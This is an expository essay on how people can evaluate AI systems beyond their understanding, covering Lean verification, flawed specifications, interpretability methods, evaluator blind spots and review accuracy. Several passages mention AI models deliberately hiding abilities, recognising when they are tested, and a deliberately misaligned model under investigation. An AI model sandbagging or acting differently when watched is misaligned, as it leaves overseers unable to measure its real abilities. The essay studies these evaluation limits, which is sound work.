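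Attitudes to computer checking have changed greatly since 1976, when some mathematicians hesitated to accept a theorem because a computer had checked part of it. In September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the mathematician Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

People can use a verified theorem immediately. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. In 1976, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on that hypothesis. A later result by Eric Bach showed that for a number n, it is enough to run a short calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln n)². For a number of 100 digits, this is about 106,000 calculations. Programmers could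 always run the test, but now they know that its answer is always right. (A slower test without this assumption has existed since 2002.)

Verification also makes it safe to rewrite a proof that nobody understands, because the checker shows whether each new version still works. Volunteers removing unused code from Alpöge's proof could cut it by only about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. ITHome reports that Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted the compact version. Reading the compact version at five seconds a line would take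 about 106 hours, and according to ITHome no mathematician had read all of it when it came out.

Verifying a proof gives people very little insight. A mathematician who was already 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis gains only 0.07 bits of information from learning that it is true. To learn more, they need a version of the proof that they can follow. According to Head Topics' summary of a WIRED article, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said that mathematicians working together could probably reduce the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

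By early December, people could follow the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. A large body of number theory puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above 1/2, these sums would sometimes exceed that limit, so there is no such zero.
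3. The zeros that matter come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with a real part of 0.4 would imply another at 0.6, which the second part excludes.

The third part is easy to understand and the second uses well-known methods, but the first is difficult. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation, written with help from three AI systems, reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves one essential bound unproved. There are complete accounts of more than 1,000 pages, but AI did much of the work on them, and Root.cz reports that no independent person had fully reviewed them. Enter.co quotes Daniel Litt as saying in November that the proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet.

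### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Formal checking can also work for software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates cryptographic programs into Lean. Existing libraries provide a mathematical *specification*, a statement of what the program should do. AI systems then write proofs that the program meets the specification, and the kernel rejects any invalid proof. The result still depends on the translation and the specification being correct.

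Suppose the engineer asks an AI system for a program that lists the unsafe columns in a bridge, with a proof that the program is correct. The specification requires every column on the list to have a stress greater than the strength of its steel. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no column that breaks the rule. To exclude that program, the engineer also requires the list to include every column whose stress is greater than its strength.

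The new specification is still wrong because it omits buckling. The four-metre column with a slenderness of 100 buckles at 197 megapascals. If its stress is 210 megapascals and the strength of the steel is 275, a program that meets the specification leaves the column off the list, and the column fails. A checker finds no error in the proof because the fault is in the specification.

The engineer can add buckling, vibration, corrosion and collisions to the list of dangers, but no proof can show that the list is complete. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed under crowds of pedestrians. It met the design standards of the time, which did not cover the sideways forces people produce when they adjust their steps to a moving deck.

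Real software has similar gaps. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of its SP1 Hypercube system in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later explained that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A proof may also describe a slightly different program from the one people run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that its developers don't guarantee that the three agree. A person has to read the Lean statements to compare them.

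Nobody can write a full specification for most advice and policy. Whether a town should repair its footbridge or replace it depends on future traffic, on costs, and on how residents weigh a year's closure against a bridge that lasts longer. Lean could check the arithmetic in an AI system's recommendation and confirm that the recommendation follows from a list of assumptions. The council would still have to judge whether those assumptions are true and whether the list leaves out something that matters to the town.

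## Explaining a model's inner workings within human limits

When nobody can fully specify an AI system's task, an evaluator may want to examine how the system reaches its answers, which can expose faults that accuracy scores hide. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, which matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given patients with asthma less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Anyone who could read the model's rule about asthma could have noticed this problem.

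A large language model has no such rule to read. A full account of how it produces a single token has billions of steps, far more than anyone can relate to one another. An account short enough to read omits most of those steps, and the fault may be in the omitted ones.

### Simulatability

Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A large model may need only a few steps per prediction. A decision tree, for example, is a branching chart of yes/no questions. A tree that is 20 questions deep can contain 1,048,575 questions, but a person answers only 20 to reach a prediction.

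Simple kinds of model can fail this test. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With 10,000 inputs, at five seconds each, a person would need about 14 hours to do this. A neural network with four inputs, three artificial neurons and one output needs only 15 multiplications. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models are interpretable by nature and neural networks are not.

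Researchers also use simulatability to test explanations of models that nobody could work through by hand. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. For example, an engineer who has read why an AI system rejected a column might predict whether the system would still reject it with both ends fixed.

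In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behavior. They found clear improvements in only two cases. LIME, which approximates a model near a single input with a simpler model, helped on tabular data. A method that compares the input with typical examples helped only with counterfactual simulation, which means predicting the model's output after the input is changed. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them, so an evaluator's favorable opinion of an explanation is weak evidence that it is useful.

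### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how an explanation's form affects the people who use it. Participants read rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system and decided which food or medicine would suit an alien. A rule might assign dairy or vegetables to an alien that is grumpy when it rains. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and wrote the rules by hand to control their form.

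Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation fitted them, or say whether changing one condition would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and showed no sign of distraction.

| What varied | Levels | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | 1, 3 or 5 | Up to about 20 seconds |
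| Length | 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome | Up to about 10 seconds |
| Repeated conditions | Each appears 2, 3, 4 or 5 times | A few seconds at most, not significant |

Each new concept added about six seconds to response times and each extra line added about one, though the effect of length was significant in only one of the two settings. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out wherever it applied. These readers had met the name only moments earlier and had to look up what it meant, so they probably could not yet use it to treat several conditions as one chunk, as a name should allow.

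None of these variations significantly changed how often people were right. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so extra difficulty may have slowed them down instead. In pilot studies, time pressure lowered accuracy considerably. The longest set of rules had ten lines, so these results don't show how people would cope with an explanation that has hundreds of parts.

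Ramaswamy and colleagues studied the number of concepts in explanations of image models. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), their participants were most accurate when an explanation had at most eight concepts, while the largest group preferred any number below 16.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

We might expect a person who can predict a model's output to notice when the output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw the same details of the same apartments,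 and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups with a model could only come from how the model was presented.

People first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow the model more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate for typical apartments.

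The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screen. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

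The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price to compare with people's estimates. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction. People without a model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

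Property experts might have noticed the third bathroom without help, but these participants were not experts. Still, the remedy takes little effort. An engineer can estimate the stress in a beam and list anything odd about the bridge before opening the AI system's explanation.

### Features and attribution graphs

A language model is far larger than a formula with eight features, so researchers have to compress it before anyone can read an explanation of it. Individual artificial neurons are poor units for that explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the neurons' activity as *sparse features*. Only a few of these are active at any moment, and many match something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym.

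In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. About 235 features were active for each token. A simple classifier like the one Gong used for the N-back task can show that a model contains particular information, but Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace how the model uses it.

They did this with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. There are also *error nodes*, which represent activity that the features failed to reproduce. A line from one feature to another has a strength A, which is the activity a of the first feature times the weight w that connects them:

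A = a × w

If one feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the next feature. If another has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.25, it contributes −0.5, and the total input is 1.

The lines can number in the millions even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes that matter least, a step called *pruning*. It ignores the signs of the lines and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, it multiplies the strengths along each path from the node to the output, then adds the results. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to the answer "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 0.9 of the input to "Texas", the influence of "Dallas" along that path is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The program ranks the nodes by total influence and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share, normally 80%.

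### One graph, from hundreds of features to a few boxes

One published graph is for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which an 18-layer research model completes with "SG". The largest set of features for this model has about 88 active per token. At that rate, a prompt of about eight tokens starts with roughly 700 active features. Ameisen and colleagues give the size of the graph at four levels of pruning:

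| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (normal setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or nodes the program removed. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean the graph explains 70% of the model's behaviour. Scores are lower on a stricter measure that rewards unbroken explanations from the prompt to the output. A graph for another prompt scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 on that measure.

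Fifty-five nodes are still too many to consider together, so researchers group nodes with similar roles into *supernodes*. Ameisen and colleagues describe this step for a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but the word matters here only because it starts with D, so the researchers group them into one supernode. In the finished diagram, three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through their first letters to "DAG".

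A reader can keep three paths in mind, but the diagram might be true of the substitute network and not of the original model. The researchers therefore tested it by intervening in the original. When they reversed the activity of the features for each word, the features for its first letter weakened, as expected from the diagram.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tests whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate step to answer a question. The model correctly answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph indicated that it first identified Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, although it also used a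 shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

These graphs leave out much of the model's calculation. They treat the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one token rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, someone had scrambled the spelling of a request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse. An evaluator is likely to want explanations for unusual inputs like this one, where the features are least reliable.

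Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The work is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that a researcher takes one to two hours to label one full graph. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour per token the 8,000-token footbridge report would take about four working years. An engineer would care most about a few tokens, such as "safe" in the conclusion. But that word may depend on thousands of earlier tokens, and the graphs grow with the length of the prompt.

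### Explanations written by other models

A language model can do much of the labelling for less than a dollar per graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for popular openly available models. Patel and colleagues used it on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature based on text that activates it, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

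In a comparison of these groups with human-made ones, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with human-made groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. When it had to pick out the texts that activate the group, it scored 82% with both. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the three failures, it missed features that were there, and in the third there were none to find. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture how the model calculates.

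Patel and colleagues also labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had a model choose ten for people to read, two of which proved interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active while Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", before the text mentioned any water. This makes far better use of people's time than having them read all 1,000 graphs, but nobody knows whether the other 990 contained anything interesting.

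Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested descriptions by prediction. One model describes a group of neurons. A second model gets only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly each token activates the group or how much the group promotes each possible output. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. They compared a model's descriptions with those of a human expert for eight groups involved in the Dallas question:

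| What the description covers | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs that the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the model because the researchers took the best of its 20 attempts at each description. The scores also come from a language model, which may infer more from a description than a person would, or may not need it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that such simulators "can bypass explanations". For example, a model that reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas" can guess that "Dallas" and "Austin" matter without the description. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with a blank or mismatched description.

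Arora and colleagues also intervened in the model, a method that doesn't depend on a simulator. They studied a prompt in which a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group of neurons that responded to "ridiculous" lowered this rate to 12%, and doubling the group's activity raised it to 90%. Switching off a different group, which responded to "pills", raised it to 88%, but also raised the share of nonsensical replies from 5% to 21%. An evaluator could use the finding about "ridiculous" without understanding the rest of the network, for example by testing other prompts with an irritated user.

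Newer methods explain a model without an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that features and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because researchers still have to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn another's activations into ordinary text, and a second to rebuild the activations from that text. The more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more of the original information the text must contain. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with other methods, and they could succeed even without the model's training data.

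Only an identical twin of the guesser could rebuild a passage from Shannon's list of guesses. Similarly, a phrase may help the second model rebuild the activations for reasons a human reader would never suspect. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. An engineer who reads that a model "is unsure about the steel" should check this, for instance by changing the steel strength in the prompt.

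### Teaching people what AlphaZero learned

All these methods try to fit a model's calculations into concepts people already have. The alternative is to teach people new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that it chose with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v that gives the chosen positions higher scores than the rejected ones:

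v · z(chosen) > v · z(rejected)

AlphaZero represents each position as a list of numbers. If the chosen position is (3, 1) and the rejected one is (1, 2), the weights (1, 0) give them scores of 3 and 1. Weights that separate chosen from rejected positions in many cases may represent an idea that guides AlphaZero's play. The researchers kept only ideas that they could teach to another version of the network through examples and that did not seem to come up in human games.

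Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from slightly easier positions. It also tested only whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, which they could do without being able to explain the idea behind them. Because the researchers had discarded ideas they could not teach to a network, the result doesn't show that people could learn every idea AlphaZero uses. Chess is also easier to teach than most subjects, since a position fits on one board and a strong program can supply the right move.

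### New words for a model's concepts

The ideas from AlphaZero had no names, which makes them hard to discuss or use in an explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models have different concepts, so describing a model in existing words will often distort what it does. They propose inventing words that both people and models can use. A good word would be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to convey precise information, as "slenderness" does for columns.

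Researchers have taught models new words by adding a token to the vocabulary for each word and adjusting only the numbers that represent that token. One such word controls the length of a model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can control a model, but not that a person can learn a concept that only the model had.

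A person would have to learn such a word from examples or a definition, and the alien experiments suggest that every unfamiliar term slows a reader down. An evaluator could learn a few dozen new words over months, as engineers learn technical vocabulary, but not thousands. They could also learn the wrong meaning. In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in plain English, and tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt. Some explanations contained ordinary English words that affected the model much as the new word did, although a human reader would see no connection between the two.

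## What an evaluator can establish about a system that sees more

An engineer who can't tell a fixed support from a sliding one on a drawing will judge both versions the same way. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a mathematical theory of evaluation on this observation. The theory implies that a system that passes an evaluator's test can detect at least the differences the evaluator can, but that the evaluator cannot tell from the test how many more it can detect.

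### Observers as groups of inputs

Mahran describes an observer by its *partition*, a division of all possible inputs into groups whose members the observer can't tell apart. The observer can be a person, an AI system or a measuring tool. Take four drawings of a beam:

| Drawing | Beam | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thin | Fixed |
| 2 | Thin | Sliding |
| 3 | Thick | Fixed |
| 4 | Thick | Sliding |

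An evaluator who notices only the thickness of the beam partitions the drawings into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. They must give drawings 1 and 2 the same verdict because the two look the same to them. More generally, let P(s) be what an observer perceives when the input is s. If the observer's response depends only on P(s), any two inputs with the same P get the same response. Learning more about how supports work wouldn't help this evaluator until they could tell the symbols apart.

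One partition *refines* another if each of its groups lies entirely inside one of the other's groups. A system that separates all four drawings has the partition {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, which refines the evaluator's. A system that detects only the supports has the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4}. Neither this partition nor the evaluator's refines the other, since each observer can separate drawings that the other confuses.

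Mahran expects this to be the usual situation for observers built differently. For example, about 6% of men have deuteranomaly, an inherited condition that makes some reds and greens hard to tell apart, but they can distinguish some paints that look identical to most people. Likewise, a network that can tell patients' race from X-rays may miss things any radiologist would notice.

### The echo test

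In Mahran's *echo test*, the evaluator sends the system an input, and the system has to return something that looks the same to the evaluator. If A is the evaluator, a reply r to the input s passes when P_A(r) = P_A(s). The evaluator who notices only thickness therefore accepts either drawing 1 or drawing 2 as a reply to drawing 1. The table shows how three systems might reply:

| Drawing sent | Accepted replies | System that separates all four | System that detects only thickness | System that detects only supports |
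|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 (fails) |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 (fails) |

The system that detects only supports has to give the same reply to drawings 1 and 3, and no reply is acceptable for both, so it must fail on at least one. If it returned drawing 3 each time, it would pass on drawing 3 but fail on drawing 1. The evaluator has to try both to be sure of catching it.

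The other two systems pass every time. Their replies differ, but this evaluator sees the same sequence from both, a thin beam twice and then a thick beam twice, and so cannot tell which system also detects the supports.

The same argument works for any number of inputs, as long as each of the evaluator's groups contains at least one possible reply:

1. If the system separates every pair that the evaluator separates, it has enough information to work out which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to. It can then return a member of that group and pass.
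2. If the system confuses a pair that the evaluator separates, it gives both inputs the same reply. That reply can't belong to two groups at once, so the system fails on one of them.
3. A system that passes on every input therefore separates at least every pair that the evaluator separates.
4. It may also separate many other pairs, because a system that does so can give exactly the same replies as one that doesn't.

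There are 15 ways to divide four drawings into groups. If the system passes the test, four of them remain possible, ranging from the evaluator's own grouping to one that separates all four drawings. Mahran proves that, if every question has an acceptable answer, no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about what the system can tell apart, so more questions about beams would not help. Finding out whether the system detects the supports requires a grader who can tell them apart. Mahran had reached a related conclusion in *Perception Lie Paradox* (2012), that a judge comparing what two observers perceive can establish that their perceptions differ but never that they are the same.

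Failing the test is harder to interpret. If a system understood the task and tried to pass, failure means that it confuses at least one pair that the evaluator can tell apart, but it may still detect many differences that the evaluator misses. A poor result doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because a system may also fail by misunderstanding the task or deliberately hiding the ability, and current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

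The same reasoning applies to the tools researchers use to examine a model's activations. If such a tool gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but if the readings are the same, the tool may have missed a difference between the representations.

### Combining evaluators

Evaluators with different blind spots can distinguish more cases together than any of them can alone. Suppose one engineer notices only the thickness of a beam and another notices only its supports. Each can sort the four drawings into just two groups. If the first reports "thick" and the second reports "sliding", together they have identified drawing 4. They have to share what they noticed and not only their verdicts, because two verdicts of "acceptable" would not identify any drawing.

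Mahran calls the combined partition the *join*. Two inputs stay in the same group only if every evaluator confuses them, so another evaluator helps only by separating a pair that all the others confuse. Ten evaluators that confuse the same pairs can distinguish no more inputs than one can, which matters for panels of AI judges because their errors are often correlated. Averaging several verdicts can still reduce random mistakes, but the theory doesn't cover that.

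In another of Mahran's examples, a judge grades worked solutions to maths problems by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can tell apart only 10 groups. A second judge, who reads only the reasoning, can tell apart two. Together they can tell apart all 20 kinds, which gives a system that can detect flawed reasoning a way to demonstrate that ability.

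### Changing what a person can separate

An observer can't discover a blind spot by looking one at a time at the inputs they confuse, because the inputs look identical to them. Looking at them side by side may help. In Mahran's theory, a sheet with two drawings on it counts as a new input, and an engineer may notice a difference there that they missed when the drawings were on separate pages.

Different lighting can also help, because two surfaces that match in colour under one lamp may differ under another. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* reports that natural light, whose colour varies with direction, makes it possible to distinguish most pairs of surfaces that match under a single light source.

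An instrument can reveal differences that people can't see under any lighting. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-gram eyepiece that converts infrared light, which people can't see, into visible colours. People's retinas showed a clear electrical response to infrared light with the device and no measurable response without it. The device also made letters visible behind a silicon wafer that blocks ordinary light.

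The choice of output also affects what a person can notice. The researchers calculated that if the device showed infrared intensity only as brightness, a person would need a difference of 23.71 milliwatts per square centimetre to notice a change. If it also used colour, 0.11 would be enough. These figures are based on standard thresholds for human vision, not a test with viewers, but they suggest that a well-designed display can let people notice differences about 200 times smaller.

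Instruments also have blind spots. In this device, a shorter wavelength and a stronger light shift the colour in a similar way, so a weak short-wavelength source and a strong long-wavelength one could look alike. An engineer who relies on an instrument should know which different inputs give similar readings.

### Noise, partial discrimination and skill

The basic theory assumes that an observer always responds to the same input in the same way. People don't, and neither do language models that choose among likely tokens at random. A system that confuses drawings 1 and 3 could therefore pass by luck. If it returns a thin beam with probability p, it passes on drawing 1 with probability p and on drawing 3 with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of passing on both is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Repeating the test deals with this kind of randomness fairly well. If the evaluator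 tries each drawing five times, the chance of passing all ten trials is at most (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

Partial discrimination is a bigger difficulty, because a partition records only whether an observer can separate two inputs, while d′ measures how well. Suppose an engineer looks at two blurred symbols, one fixed and one sliding, and has a d′ of 0.5. Asked which is fixed, they will be right about 64% of the time. If their errors are independent across looks, averaging 16 looks multiplies d′ by √16, raising it to 2 and their accuracy to about 92%. Whether the engineer "can separate" the symbols therefore depends on how many looks they get. Mahran leaves open whether the theory can be extended to such cases.

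The full guarantee also requires the evaluator to try every input, which is rarely possible, and a pass on a sample is much weaker evidence. If a system confuses exactly one pair among 1,000 drawings and the evaluator tries 100 of them at random, there is about a 1% chance that the sample includes both drawings in the pair.

The most important restriction is that a system can detect a difference without using it well. A photocopier passes the echo test because it returns an exact copy of every drawing, but it can't determine whether a beam will hold. Mahran accepts this and claims only that discrimination is necessary for competence. A system that can't tell a fixed support from a sliding one must sometimes be wrong when the correct answer depends on the difference. Harder questions may therefore show a great deal about whether a system understands structures, even if they show nothing more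 about which drawings it can tell apart.

### Lower and upper bounds on ability

Tests of ability also give lower bounds more easily than upper ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that completes a task has shown it can, while one that fails might succeed with better instructions or tools. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. With different supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

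The evaluators in this case could recognise a successful attack all along, so a sharper evaluator would not have raised the 5%. Giving the model better tools raised it. Mahran's explanation covers a different situation, in which the system already detects a difference and the evaluator can't tell that it does.

A test can also run out of difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and a program can check the results. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that the best models could reliably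 do all but about a dozen of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the 95% confidence range extended to 60 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Judging by visible results

An evaluator who can't make fine distinctions can still judge a much stronger system if success is easy to see. A chess novice may have no idea why an engine moved its rook, but can see who won once the game is over. The result reflects differences between moves that the novice couldn't judge directly.

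The novice can even estimate how much stronger the engine is. In the usual chess rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess ratings, a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 600 points to 97%. If an engine had a 600-point lead over a human champion and draws were impossible, it would win all 100 games of a 100-game match only about 5% of the time. Winning all 100 is good evidence that the engine is at least 600 points stronger, but its true lead could be 1,000 or 3,000 points. To raise the lower bound, a novice evaluating the engine needs to test it against a stronger opponent, such as another engine, but doesn't need to know more about chess.

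Winning a game doesn't show that every move was good. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions that a novice could recognise. It tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect who should win, so the rating shouldn't change. It changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). In another position, the engine's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move the engine had recommended.

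A contradiction proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. The method misses errors that are the same in both versions. An engineer can use it on the footbridge by asking an AI system about the same design with different loads. If the system rates the bridge safe with 100 people on it but unsafe when 20 of them leave and the rest stay where they are, something is probably wrong with its analysis.

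Visible results are less useful when failures are rare or take years to appear. Suppose a bridge would collapse in a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. It has about a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years, so a decade without trouble is weak evidence that a bridge is sound, and engineers have to judge the design before such a flood comes.

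## How accurately people judge answers they could not have produced

A person reviewing an AI system's answers can accept all of them without checking. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer's verdicts will also be right 90% of the time. This accuracy is the *deference baseline*. In most of the experiments that measured it, people who reviewed an AI system's answers did no better than this, even though they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

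### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 10% of the right answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Review | 81 | 5 | 86 |

This reviewer has a d′ of about 1.3, which is far better than guessing. They still do worse than the baseline because they have nine chances to reject a right answer for every chance to catch a wrong one. If the system is right with probability p, a review raises accuracy only when

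H / F > p / (1 − p)

where H is the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects and F is the share of right answers they reject. At 90% the ratio has to exceed 9, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. The same reviewer therefore adds less as the system improves.

Accuracy counts accepting an error and rejecting a right answer equally, though one is often worse than the other. This review lets through five fewer errors but rejects nine right answers, so it is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Accepting an error in a footbridge design does far more harm than rejecting a sound design, so the engineer should review it even if their share of correct verdicts drops to 86%.

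### Trust without feedback

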